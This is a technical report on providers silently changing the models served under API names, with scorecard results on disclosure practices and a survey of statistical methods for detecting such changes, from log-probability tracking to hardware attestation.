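A researcher who ran an experiment on deepseek-chat from 20 to 30 September 2025 would have used three different models. Versions served under the same name could differ greatly. DeepSeek reported that V3 scored 39.6 on AIME, a mathematics competition, and that V3-0324 scored 59.4. An experiment described only as using "deepseek-chat, March 2025" could have used either model. In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed the name at another model, V4-Flash, and announced that it would discontinue the name in July.

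DeepSeek gave each of these releases a name and a date, so they are not silent updates under Abraham and Bucknall's definition. But it announced them in a log on a web page, and a program that sent the same model name every day would have kept receiving valid answers. The log helps only customers who read it and recorded when they sent their requests.

DeepSeek has also changed the models behind the more specific-looking names that replaced deepseek-chat. The name deepseek-v4-flash referred to three models in less than five months. It first referred to a preview model, from April 2026. On 31 July DeepSeek replaced the preview with a retrained model of the same size and design. On 10 September it retired that model and temporarily redirected the name to V4.1 Flash, which has a new design. DeepSeek also introduced the name deepseek-flash for V4.1 Flash, and replaced the model behind that name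 on 17 October.

#### The V4 Pro redirect that DeepSeek withdrew

DeepSeek planned to do the same with its larger model. When it announced V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek (2026) said that from 04:00 UTC on 14 September it would send all requests for deepseek-v4-pro to V4.1 Flash, and charge V4.1 Flash's lower rates, until it released V4.1 Pro. It justified this by citing tests in which V4.1 Flash beat V4 Pro on performance, cost and speed.

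The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026), written the same day, explained why developers objected to a cheaper and apparently better model. A retired model usually returns an error or stays available for a while at a fixed address, so developers can move when they are ready. A redirect would have moved them all at once, whether or not they had tested the replacement. One developer had checked a process on V4 Pro and did not want to begin testing V4.1 Flash on live work. Another, who ran educational software, said each new model followed the safety instructions slightly differently and so required another content review. A redirect does keep programs running for customers who missed the notice.

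According to IT之家's *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, DeepSeek announced the redirect on 9 September, postponed it on 10 September and withdrew it on 11 September, before it took effect. DeepSeek's change log confirms that V4 Pro would stay available after 14 September with the same billing, "in response to user demand".

But the original announcement, including the redirect, was still on DeepSeek's website in November 2026. A customer who read only that page would conclude that every answer from deepseek-v4-pro since 14 September had come from V4.1 Flash. Customers can check this against their bills, because V4 Pro cost more than three times as much per output token as V4.1 Flash. If the charges stayed at the V4 Pro rate, the redirect probably did not happen.

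#### Together AI's replacement of a Mistral model

In January 2026 Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Mistral made both models, but the second has about twice as many weights and belongs to a later generation. Chauvin describes the redirect as silent, even though Together AI had announced it publicly. That seems fair for a program already in use, which would have kept sending a name with an exact version number and receiving answers from a different model. A customer who read only Mistral's release notes could also have missed the announcement, since it came from Together AI, which hosts the models.

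### The Silent Updates Scorecard

These cases show only what can happen to a name. Abraham and Bucknall built the Silent Updates Scorecard to find out what providers generally disclose. It covers nine companies that serve their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts (AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate). Each of the nine companies had a public API, had published some safety documentation and plausibly fell under the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI.

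The Scorecard has 29 questions about version names, change logs, differences between chatbot and API, retirement of old models, safety evaluations, repeatability and outside monitoring. Most earn one point for a yes, but those that ask for a number of days earn up to three. Abraham and Bucknall fixed the scoring rules in advance. One of them then scored the providers using public documents and ordinary API access, recording a source, a date and the exact passage for each score. The other checked whether the evidence, more than 270 entries, supported the scores. Where every provider scored zero on a question, they searched for counterexamples before accepting the result.

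The nine companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%:

| Provider | Points | Share of applicable maximum | Safety-evaluation items met, of 7 | Terms allow benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 23 | 62.2% | 4 | No |
| Cohere | 22 | 62.9% | 3 | No |
| Anthropic | 20 | 54.1% | 5 | No |
| Google | 18 | 48.6% | 4 | No |
| xAI | 15 | 40.5% | 4 | No |
| Mistral | 15 | 40.5% | 0 | No |
| DeepSeek | 15 | 40.5% | 0 | Yes |
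| AI21 | 12 | 34.3% | 2 | Yes |
| Meta | 8 | 21.6% | 4 | Yes |

Cohere scored fewer points than OpenAI but has a slightly higher percentage because two questions about chatbots did not apply to it. The totals are a rough guide at best. A company can earn up to nine points, about a quarter of the maximum, on three questions about notice periods and how long models stay in service, but only one point for letting outsiders trace a served model to its safety evaluation.

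The answers to individual questions are more informative. All nine companies include a version or date in their model names, but only five document an identifier that customers can pin, and only two publish a list that matches aliases to snapshots. Eight keep a change log, mostly for new models and prices, and only two use it to report changes that affect safety. The paper gives conflicting figures for how many companies describe changes in the behaviour of individual versions, with four of nine in the sentence and three in the bracketed score beside it.

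Seven of the nine companies also have their own chatbot, and none of the seven discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot uses. Only Mistral includes chatbot updates in its change log for developers.

The hosts answered four additional questions, about the underlying version, deployment details such as quantization, fixed identifiers and historical records. Six scored three out of four and Fireworks AI scored two, but hosts with the same score differed in what they provided. Only Together AI published the numerical precision of its models, and Replicate offered the strongest way to identify a fixed version.

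#### What the scores cannot establish

Only one person scored the companies, so the scores may reflect that person's reading of ambiguous questions. The second author checked the evidence but did not score separately, so how often two raters would agree is unknown. Meta also kept its API behind a waiting list for part of the study. Abraham and Bucknall recorded what they could not check there as unknown, which makes Meta's low total especially hard to interpret.

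The Scorecard also measures only what companies make public. DeepSeek and Mistral met none of the seven items on safety evaluations, but they may have run tests without publishing them. Abraham and Bucknall stress that a low score is not evidence of misconduct. The rater could not see hidden instructions, routing or changes to the weights, so a high score does not show that a company's models stay the same. Much of the documentation dates from around May 2026, and companies may have changed their practices since.

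### From the served model to its safety evaluation

Seven of the nine companies report numerical safety results, and six compare the safety of successive versions. But it is difficult to connect those results to the model that answers a request. Abraham and Bucknall call this connection the chain of custody, a term police use for the record of who has held a piece of evidence. It links the identifier the API returns, the snapshot the company evaluated and the content policy that applied to that snapshot.

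The study checked whether each company's latest safety document named a unique version, whether customers could still call that version, and whether the methods were detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Customers can check the same things before relying on a published result. If the document does not name a version, the result describes a family of models at best. If the version is no longer available, nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

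They did not find a complete chain at any of the nine companies. Anthropic came closest. It was the only company to name an evaluated version that customers could call, and it stated that it had tested the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7. However, some of its results on dangerous capabilities were the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but that score may not describe the model customers use.

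#### Tracing GPT-5

GPT-5 is one of the best-documented models in the study. OpenAI published a forty-page system card, a report on the model's safety and abilities, that scored several variants on different kinds of harmful request. An auditor checking whether those scores apply to the GPT-5 that a business uses through the API would run into several problems.

The auditor might send a request to gpt-5-2025-08-07 and receive the same name back. The system card, however, gives scores for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. These names refer to families of models that may change over time, and the card does not match either name to a dated snapshot. The auditor can only guess from the release date that OpenAI tested the August snapshot, though that guess may well be right.

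Even if OpenAI confirmed the match, the auditor could not check the returned label from outside, and Abraham and Bucknall found no public way to do so at any of the nine companies. A provider could add the missing name to the system card in one line, but proving the label accurate would take more, such as a signed statement from the hardware that runs the model.

The content policy raises a similar problem. OpenAI applies its usage policies to the whole service rather than to particular snapshots, as did every other company in the study. If the policy changed between the evaluation and the request, the auditor could not tell which edition governed the tests. This matters when a score measures how often the model refuses forbidden requests, because what counts as forbidden may have changed even if the model has not.

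The remaining option is to repeat the tests on the current API and compare the results with the published scores. A close match would suggest that those scores still describe the model fairly well, although it would not prove that the weights are the same. The auditor would need OpenAI's prompts and scoring method, and would have to consider whether the contract allows the testing.

### What a content hash adds

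Abraham and Bucknall found one practice that could strengthen the chain. Replicate, which hosts models from many developers, identifies each deployed version by a content hash, a short string of characters computed from a file of any size. Changing even one bit of the file produces a different string, and with a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that produce the same string.

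An evaluator can publish the hash of the version they tested, and anyone can later use it to request that version. Unlike an alias, the hash belongs to a specific set of bytes, so Replicate cannot change the contents without breaking the match. The hash also identifies the version more exactly than a date, since a company could release two builds on the same day.

Abraham and Bucknall conclude that the evaluator can verify that the served version is bit-for-bit identical to the tested one. This is slightly overstated for someone with only API access. A person with the files can recompute the hash and compare it, but a customer who only sends the hash in a request still relies on Replicate to run the corresponding files.

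A hash also covers only the files that went into it. If the packaged program downloads its weights when it starts, or passes requests to another company's API, the model can change while the hash stays the same. Different hardware can produce slightly different answers from the same files, and a host can add a filter outside the package. Two different hashes show that the packages differ, but not whether the difference is a new set of weights or a corrected spelling mistake in a comment.

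Even with these gaps, the practice improves on a name that the provider can reassign to another version, and Replicate's use of it shows that it works in a commercial service. Developers of closed models could publish a hash of their weights without releasing the weights. Outsiders could not check the hash on their own, but an auditor with access to the files could. The company also could not later claim to have tested a different version.

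### Contracts that restrict benchmarking

Repeating a provider's tests may break its terms of service. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine companies as restricting benchmarking, including the four that score highest on their Scorecard. Cohere's terms explicitly forbid using the service for "benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) have broader clauses against using their services to compete with them.

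The figure of six therefore depends on how one reads those clauses. A court might never read a ban on building a rival product as a ban on measuring how often a model refuses dangerous requests. Abraham and Bucknall count both kinds of clause as restrictions because either may deter a cautious researcher. That is reasonable as a measure of discouragement, but only Cohere's wording names benchmarking.

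In July 2025 Anthropic enforced such a clause against a competitor, cutting off OpenAI's access to Claude under its terms on competing products. Press reports at the time listed benchmarking among its concerns. The case shows that a provider can end a test by closing an account, though Anthropic might treat a university or a public auditor differently from a direct rival. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for testing in the public interest, which would protect researchers from losing access in this way.

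Moving to another host does not necessarily solve the problem. Together AI's terms also prohibit "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

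## Detect that the served system has changed

Model names and change logs show only the changes that the provider discloses. To notice an unannounced change, a customer has to compare answers over time, but answers vary even when the system stays the same. The company that sorts complaints might send the ticket about the double payment 100 times in May and get "billing" 90 times and "account" 10 times. If it gets "billing" 80 times and "account" 20 times in June, the model may have changed, or the difference may be chance.

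### Comparing two samples

The company needs to know whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. It starts from the null hypothesis that they did, so that for every prompt *x* in its fixed probe set (the prompts it sends again and again, unchanged)

*P*₁(*y* | *x*) = *P*₂(*y* | *x*),

where *P*₁ describes the served system in May and *P*₂ describes it in June.

A permutation test can check this. The company shuffles the 200 answers from both months together, splits them into two piles of 100 and counts the "billing" answers in each. It repeats this thousands of times. Roughly 7% of the shuffles produce a difference of ten or more. This proportion, the p-value, is above the usual 5% threshold, so the company shouldn't declare a change. If it had collected 1,000 answers a month in the same proportions, almost no shuffle would produce so large a gap, and the evidence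 of a change would be very strong.

A detector can raise a false alarm or miss a real change. Its power is the probability that it catches a given change. Researchers often summarise both kinds of error in a score called the AUC, the probability that the detector gives a higher reading to a changed system than to an unchanged one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes drift within one named model from the substitution of one model for another. A customer can detect drift by comparing an endpoint with its own earlier outputs, but detecting substitution requires a trusted reference, such as a copy of the weights or the developer's own API, because an endpoint that served the wrong model from the first day would still match its earlier outputs.

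### Detection with log probabilities

Some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer. If the model gives "billing" a probability of 0.60 and "account" 0.40, a single response includes both figures, as −0.51 and −0.92. A customer who sees only the text gets one of the two words per answer, and would need tens of thousands of answers to notice that 0.60 had become 0.59.

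These numbers fluctuate too, because of rounding on busy servers and differences between machines. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, Log Probability Tracking, that averages the numbers to deal with this.

The tester sends a prompt consisting of the single letter "x", asks for one token of output and records the log probabilities of the top candidates, of which providers return between 5 and 20. After repeating this in two periods, the tester averages the values for each token. If a token is missing from one of the lists, the lowest value on that list takes its place, since the true value cannot be higher. With *n* tokens in all, and averages *a*ᵢ in the first period and *b*ᵢ in the second, the test statistic is

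*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|.

Suppose three tokens average −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 in May and −0.62, −1.05 and −3.30 in June. The absolute differences are 0.12, 0.15 and 0.30, so *S*, their mean, is 0.19. The tester then shuffles the May and June responses as before. If 12 of 1,000 shuffles give an *S* of 0.19 or more, the p-value is 0.012.

A single-letter prompt can reveal a change in how a model writes code or sorts complaints, because training and quantization usually alter weights throughout the model and so also affect its response to unrelated prompts. Chauvin and colleagues tried 16 prompts, and the longest, at 33 tokens, improved the AUC by only about 0.01 over the letter "x".

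#### The TinyChange benchmark

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered versions of a given model. Some versions are trained for another 1 to 512 steps, while others have random noise added to their weights or a fraction of their weights removed. They applied the benchmark to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, and compared their method with Model Equality Testing, which compares longer texts, and with a test of accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions.

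| Method | AUC on TinyChange | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log Probability Tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume one sample per prompt every hour, at the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A comparison uses several samples from each period, so collecting the samples for the 14-cent check takes some hours.

Log Probability Tracking scored higher than the algebra questions, but its lead is uncertain because the 95% intervals for the two scores overlap widely. Its advantage is clearer on the smallest changes. It reliably detected the removal of about a thousandth of the weights, whereas the algebra test reliably detected removals only once they reached a sixteenth, and Model Equality Testing only once they reached half. All three methods did poorly at detecting LoRA, which trains a small set of weights added to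 a frozen model. A single LoRA step changed one of the test models several thousand times less than a step of ordinary training.

#### Hourly checks on 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues also sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers. They had no record of when real changes happened, so they used a strict rule. They compared each run of 24 responses with the previous 24 and reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and exceeded its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations. An *S* of 1.0 means token probabilities changed by an average factor of about 2.7. The field study could therefore detect only fairly large changes, so it was less sensitive than the laboratory tests, which could detect a single training step.

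Hosted models can evidently change even when their weights are downloadable. Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of those changes affected open-weight models. That share is partly due to most of the monitoring covering companies that host such models, but the rates differed too. The 33 endpoints run by OpenAI and xAI had one suspected change in a combined 9.7 years of observation, while the other 156 endpoints had 36 in 33.1 years, or about one per endpoint per year.

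Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. In one case on the host Chutes, the text of the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer.

The method's main limit is that it needs log probabilities, which most endpoints don't return. In 2025 only 164 of the 710 endpoints that answered on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. A provider can also make the requests more expensive, as OpenAI did on 24 September 2025 when it began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models for customers who reached them through OpenRouter. A test of the first token can miss a change that appears only later in the answer, such as a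 greater tendency to stop early.

### Detection from text alone

#### Comparing whole answers

Without log probabilities, the tester has to estimate the distributions from the answers themselves. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measured the distance between two distributions by asking whether answers resemble others from the same source more than they resemble answers from the other source. If *k* scores the similarity of two answers, *y* and *y*′ come from the first source and *z* and *z*′ from the second, the distance is

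*D* = E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z*′)] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *z*)].

For the ticket sorter, let *k* be 1 when two labels match and 0 when they don't. If the May and June percentages were exact, two May answers would match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and two June answers with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A May answer and a June answer would match with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The distance is 0.82 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.74 = 0.02, and it would be zero if the percentages were the same. *AgentProv* (2026) uses this kind of exact-match comparison on the tools that a model calls.

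Exact matches are of little use for longer answers, since two 50-token texts are rarely identical. Gao and colleagues therefore counted the positions where two answers contain the same token. For example, "The payment failed twice" and "The payment failed again" match in three of four positions.

The test was evaluated on five open models, using ten answers to each of 25 prompts. Each prompt gave the opening of a Wikipedia passage for the model to continue. Across combinations of model and alteration, the test detected quantization or watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern in the text) a median of 77.4% of the time. It was much worse at distinguishing models run with 16-bit numbers from those run with 32-bit numbers.

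In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar per audit. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from the published weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision, and 11 of the 31 did. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI's endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

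Model Equality Testing's low score on TinyChange is consistent with these results. The test is good at detecting a different model or heavy quantization, but TinyChange's small training steps alter long texts too little for the test to detect reliably with ten samples per prompt.

#### Border inputs

A tester can learn far more from a model's text output by choosing prompts for which two or more outputs are almost equally likely. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) calls these prompts border inputs and presents B3IT, a method that tracks them and relies on the effect of a low temperature.

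Let *g* be the gap between the scores of the top two tokens. If no other token matters, the first has probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*g*/*T*))

at temperature *T*. Take *T* = 0.1. When the tokens are tied, *g* is 0 and each appears half the time. If an update moves the gap to 0.2, the odds become exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1, and the split shifts from 50/50 to about 88/12. At a temperature of 1, the same update would give only 55/45.

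If the first token leads by 5 on another prompt, the odds in its favour at *T* = 0.1 are exp(50) to 1. An update that reduces the lead to 4.8 changes the odds to exp(48) to 1. This makes the second token about seven times more likely, but its probability is still less than one in a hundred billion billion, so it won't appear in practice. The update changed the gap by 0.2 on both prompts, but sampling can detect the change only on the tied one.

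According to the theory, when there are two possible tokens, the ratio of signal to sampling noise is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)/*T*², where *p* is the probability of one token and *T* is the temperature. As *T* approaches zero, this ratio grows without limit for a prompt where the two tokens are tied and falls to zero for any other prompt.

Rounding creates many exact ties, which would otherwise be rare. To find border inputs, the tester sends thousands of very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one first token. The researchers found at least one border input on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how many prompts they tried and whether they counted models that had to reason before answering.

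The monitoring test uses five border inputs and samples each three times. Few samples are needed because a changed model usually returns only one of the two tied tokens. A single input would often give a false alarm, because an even tie produces the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time even when the model hasn't changed. If the ties are even and independent, all five inputs will do this by chance in about one check in a thousand.

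On an extended version of TinyChange, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best competing text-only method, a temperature-zero form of Model Equality Testing, reached 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One coincided with Together AI's redirect of its Mistral model, so at least one detection has a known cause, though a switch to an entirely different model is easy to detect.

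B3IT works only if the tester can see the first token and set the temperature. Some reasoning models do not expose the first token, and the version of Anthropic's interface from 21 October 2026 no longer accepts a temperature setting. Border inputs are specific to one model, so a tester may have to find new ones after every change. Chauvin also reports that many endpoints behave differently at a temperature of exactly zero than just above it, which the researchers could not explain. A tester should therefore use the same temperature throughout.

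#### Repeated fingerprints

Stability Monitor, described in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026), sends the same general set of prompts to every endpoint, so the tester doesn't have to search for special ones. It collects 800 very short answers for each fingerprint, usually every few hours. A separate program turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers lie close together. To compare two fingerprints, the tester takes twice the average distance between an old and a new answer to each prompt, then subtracts both the average distance between two old answers and the average distance between two new ones. The tester adds up the results for all the prompts and runs a permutation test.

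The researchers made five kinds of change to models on their own server, without adjusting the monitor. The monitor raised an alarm at the next hourly fingerprint when they replaced the model with one from another family, upgraded it, changed the serving software or quantized the weights. It needed 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The largest model in the examples they give had 14 billion weights, so the test provides little evidence about the largest commercial systems.

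Results on live endpoints varied widely by host. In November 2025, the version of Kimi K2 served by its developer, Moonshot, showed no change, while almost every new fingerprint of DeepInfra's version triggered an alarm. DeepInfra may have been making constant changes or sending requests to a varying mixture of machines. In December, an alarm on the host Parasail had a confirmed cause: one of its machines had failed, and Parasail had moved to another hardware supplier.

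#### Choices and random numbers

When asked for a random number, a language model picks some numbers more often than others. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use such patterns to check relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. They ask five questions with a limited choice of answers, such as letters, numbers or colours, 50 times each. They then use a chi-squared test to compare the counts with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted endpoint. The test measures how far the counts are from what we would expect if both sets of answers came from the same distribution.

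This produces five p-values, *p*₁ to *p*₅, which they combine as

*T* = (1/5) Σⱼ tan[π(½ − *p*ⱼ)].

The formula lets one informative question outweigh four uninformative ones. If one p-value is 0.001 and the others are 0.5, the first contributes about 318 to the sum and the others contribute nothing. *T* is then about 64, which corresponds to a combined p-value of 0.005. Averaging the five p-values would hide this evidence by giving 0.4.

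Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 current models for another, and the test clearly distinguished the two models in nearly every case. For the four models whose costs they examined, it was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost between $0.003 and $0.048 per audit, plus an initial cost of up to $0.96 for the stored answers. But complete substitutions like these are much easier to detect than the single training steps in TinyChange. The test also sometimes rejected the right model when only its settings had changed.

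#### Word counts and tone

A company that already generates large amounts of text can check whether the style of that text has changed. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) measured features such as word count, vocabulary and emotional tone in invented reviews, news stories and tweets, then compared samples with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For word count, the test calculates the share of texts in each sample that fall below each length, then measures the largest gap between the two samples' shares at any one length.

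Word count, the simplest feature, worked best. With 11,000 texts in each sample, it almost always detected a three-point difference in the percentage of texts written by a newer OpenAI model, but never detected a two-point difference. Samples this large are expensive. At about 280 tokens per text, the typical length for the newer model, one new sample would cost around $37 at GPT-4.1's output price. The OpenAI models are obsolete, so the exact figures may no longer hold.

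A second experiment is more relevant to changes in hidden instructions. Dima and colleagues told a Llama model, in its hidden instructions, to ignore the statement that it was "the darkest and saddest LLM ever". Each of its book reviews looked normal, but the average sentiment score across 3,000 of them fell from 0.584 to 0.420. An instruction to ignore being the "brightest and happiest" also lowered the score, to 0.480. The test detected the instructions' effect, but nobody could have guessed their content from the direction of the shift.

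### False alarms in continuous monitoring

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. That may be acceptable for a single audit. But an hourly monitor runs 8,760 tests a year (24 × 365) on each endpoint, which produces an average of 438 false alarms. For 189 endpoints, that is nearly 83,000 a year. Nobody will investigate them all, and the staff will probably start to ignore real alarms too.

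Repeated tests still raise many false alarms when their data overlap. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) examined the common practice of repeating a test at the 5% significance level on the most recent data every time a new observation arrives. The test raised at least one false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. In 16 of the 60 streams where Li introduced a real change, it raised an alarm before the change happened.

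One remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year of hourly tests below 5%, the tester can divide 0.05 by the 8,760 tests and require a p-value below about 0.000006. A permutation test would need hundreds of thousands of shuffles to measure a p-value that small. Because the rule applies to each hour separately, a slight but lasting change might also never trigger an alarm. The threshold of 12 standard deviations in the study of 189 endpoints is similarly strict, but its false-alarm rate has not been calculated, which is one reason to call the study's 37 findings suspected changes.

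A better method for continuous use accumulates evidence from one test to the next. Each result becomes an e-value, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. The monitor multiplies them:

*M*ₜ = *e*₁ × *e*₂ × … × *e*ₜ.

The monitor works like a gambler who starts with one dollar and repeatedly bets everything on a change, with *M* as the gambler's current money. If nothing changes, the bets are at best fair, so the gambler is unlikely ever to get rich. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) uses Ville's inequality to bound that probability. If nothing changes, the probability that *M* ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the monitoring lasts. An alarm threshold of 20 therefore keeps the risk of a false alarm to at most 5%.

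Eight results of 1.5 in a row multiply to 25.6 and trigger the alarm, although none would be convincing alone. Stability Monitor uses a method of this kind, which helps explain how it detected the small change in temperature after 18 fingerprints. With 189 endpoints and a 5% risk for each, at most about nine endpoints are expected to ever raise a false alarm, compared with tens of thousands of false alarms a year from the hourly test.

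This guarantee covers only false alarms caused by chance. Suppose an endpoint has used different machines at night for a year, and the tester collected the first sample at noon. Answers collected at night come from a different distribution, so an alarm is statistically correct even though the provider's routine hasn't changed. The first sample should therefore cover several days, including busy and quiet hours. The tester can also require a minimum size of change, as Chauvin and colleagues did.

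The tools used to detect changes can themselves change. Many companies have one language model score another's answers, and a silent update to the judge could look like a decline in the product. Li suggests mixing in a fixed set of old answers that people have already scored. The product cannot affect these, so if the judge's scores for them move, the judge has changed. In tests with a real switch between two Gemini models as judge, the method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. The program Stability Monitor uses to convert answers into numbers also needs to be checked for changes, because an update to it could make every endpoint appear to change on the same day.

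### When a provider substitutes models deliberately

The methods so far work best when the provider isn't trying to evade them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how well detectors work when a provider serves a cheaper model and tries to hide it.

Tests based only on text did poorly when the substitute was very similar to the advertised model, such as a quantized copy. Programs trained to recognise a model's style did no better than chance at telling the two apart, and their scores on standard benchmarks were usually too close to distinguish them. Asking the model for its name did not help, because its answer depends partly on its hidden instructions. Comparing output distributions worked better in some cases, but it lost power when only some of the answers came from the substitute. Any fixed set of questions is also weak because a provider may recognise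 it.

Log probabilities were more informative, but Cai and colleagues found that they varied between machines and versions of the serving software. The tester also needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison, which rules out most closed models, and a provider can stop returning log probabilities. The researchers concluded that no software method available to customers could reliably expose a determined provider.

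Later methods weaken part of that conclusion. Stability Monitor detected a quantized model from text, and B3IT is far more sensitive than the tests that Cai and colleagues tried. But these experiments did not include a provider trying to deceive the tester. Chauvin and colleagues argue that a provider that treated test questions specially would risk inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being caught would harm its reputation more than an undisclosed update would. These risks give most companies a reason not to try it, but an auditor cannot treat them as proof that a company hasn't.

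Cai and colleagues therefore recommend hardware attestation. Some recent processors contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents the server's owner cannot secretly read or alter. Typically, the hardware hashes the software and weights it loads, then signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one published for the model. Attestation would provide evidence that the server is actually running the files the hash identifies, which a content hash alone does not.

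The slowdown from the protection seems bearable. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-weight Llama model on one NVIDIA H100 processor with and without it. With 64 requests at once, the protected model produced 2.9% fewer tokens per second and took 79 milliseconds instead of 68 to produce the first token. With a single request, it was about 15% slower. Providers care most about speed under heavy load, since they charge by the token. The test doesn't show what happens with a very large model spread over many processors.

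The harder obstacle is cooperation, because the provider needs suitable hardware and has to offer the signed statements, and someone has to publish hashes that customers can trust. Customers also need to be able to inspect the serving software, since a genuine signature on an unknown program proves little. They have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. Like a content hash, the signed statement doesn't cover a filter or an instruction added elsewhere.

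### Choosing a method

The best detection method depends mainly on what the API returns and whether the tester has a trusted reference. The costs of the first two methods are based on GPT-4.1's prices.

| Situation | Method | Size of change it has detected | Cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The API returns log probabilities | Log Probability Tracking | One step of training, on small models | $0.14 a year for one request an hour | Most endpoints don't return them |
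| Text only, with a temperature setting | B3IT | Small changes to weights, AUC 0.9 | $2.20 a year for hourly checks | Border inputs may need replacing after a change |
| Text only, with a copy of the weights | Model Equality Testing | Quantization and watermarks, median power 77.4% | Under $1 per audit | Weak on very small changes |
| A reseller, with access to a trusted endpoint | Five limited-choice questions | Complete substitution | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit, plus stored answers | New settings can look like a new model |
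| A continuous record for many endpoints | Stability Monitor | Quantization, or a temperature change of 0.1 after 18 checks | 800 short requests per check | Ordinary hardware variation can trigger alarms |
| A large supply of generated text | Linguistic features | A three-point shift in the mix of two models | 11,000 texts per sample | Expensive, and tested mainly on old models |
| A provider that cooperates | Hardware attestation | Any difference in the attested files | About 3% of throughput on a busy server | Depends on the provider and the chip maker |

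The sensitivities in the table come from different experiments, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Log Probability Tracking and B3IT are cheap enough to run all the time and can trigger more expensive tests when they detect a change. It makes sense for the company that sorts tickets to run a cheap monitor on the exact endpoint it uses, and to keep a larger set of its own tickets ready for testing when the monitor raises an alarm.

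An alarm doesn't identify the cause. Chauvin and colleagues state that their method cannot distinguish infrastructure changes from model updates. If the company can't find the cause in its request log or learn it from the provider, the cause may remain unknown, as it did for most of the 37 suspected changes.

An alarm also doesn't show that the change did any harm. A border input can switch from one token to another while every ticket keeps its correct label, and an update that improves the sorting will trigger the same alarm as one that damages it. Gao and colleagues found that their distance measure accounted for only about 39% of the variation in accuracy on a programming test. The company has to test the new system on complaints to find out whether it still sorts them correctly.

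## Measure what a change did to the task

To find out whether a change in the served system sends tickets to the wrong desk, the company that sorts complaints has to run the same tickets through the old and new systems and compare the results. It should save the old system's answers in advance, because the old system may no longer be available unless the company pinned a snapshot.

### Choose cases from the real task

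The best source of test cases is the company's own log. The company might draw 500 tickets at random from recent months and ask two staff members to label each one without seeing the model's answer.

A public benchmark can miss what a product depends on. For *Zeno* (2023), Cabrera, Fu and colleagues interviewed 18 people who build machine-learning systems. One interviewee's team had used Google's speech-to-text service until an update stopped it from detecting filler words such as "um". Most customers probably prefer transcripts without filler words, but this team's product needed them, so the team switched to Amazon's service. A standard transcription test might have scored the update as an improvement.

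The sample should include tickets that the old system got wrong. If the old system got every test case right, even an excellent update can only add errors. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, gave 2,000 exam questions to Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1. Among 187 questions that the older version nearly always got right, the newer one did reliably worse on 105 and reliably better on none. Among 454 that the older version nearly always got wrong, the newer one did better on 163 and worse on none. A test set built only from old bug reports has the opposite bias and will make almost any new version look better than it is.

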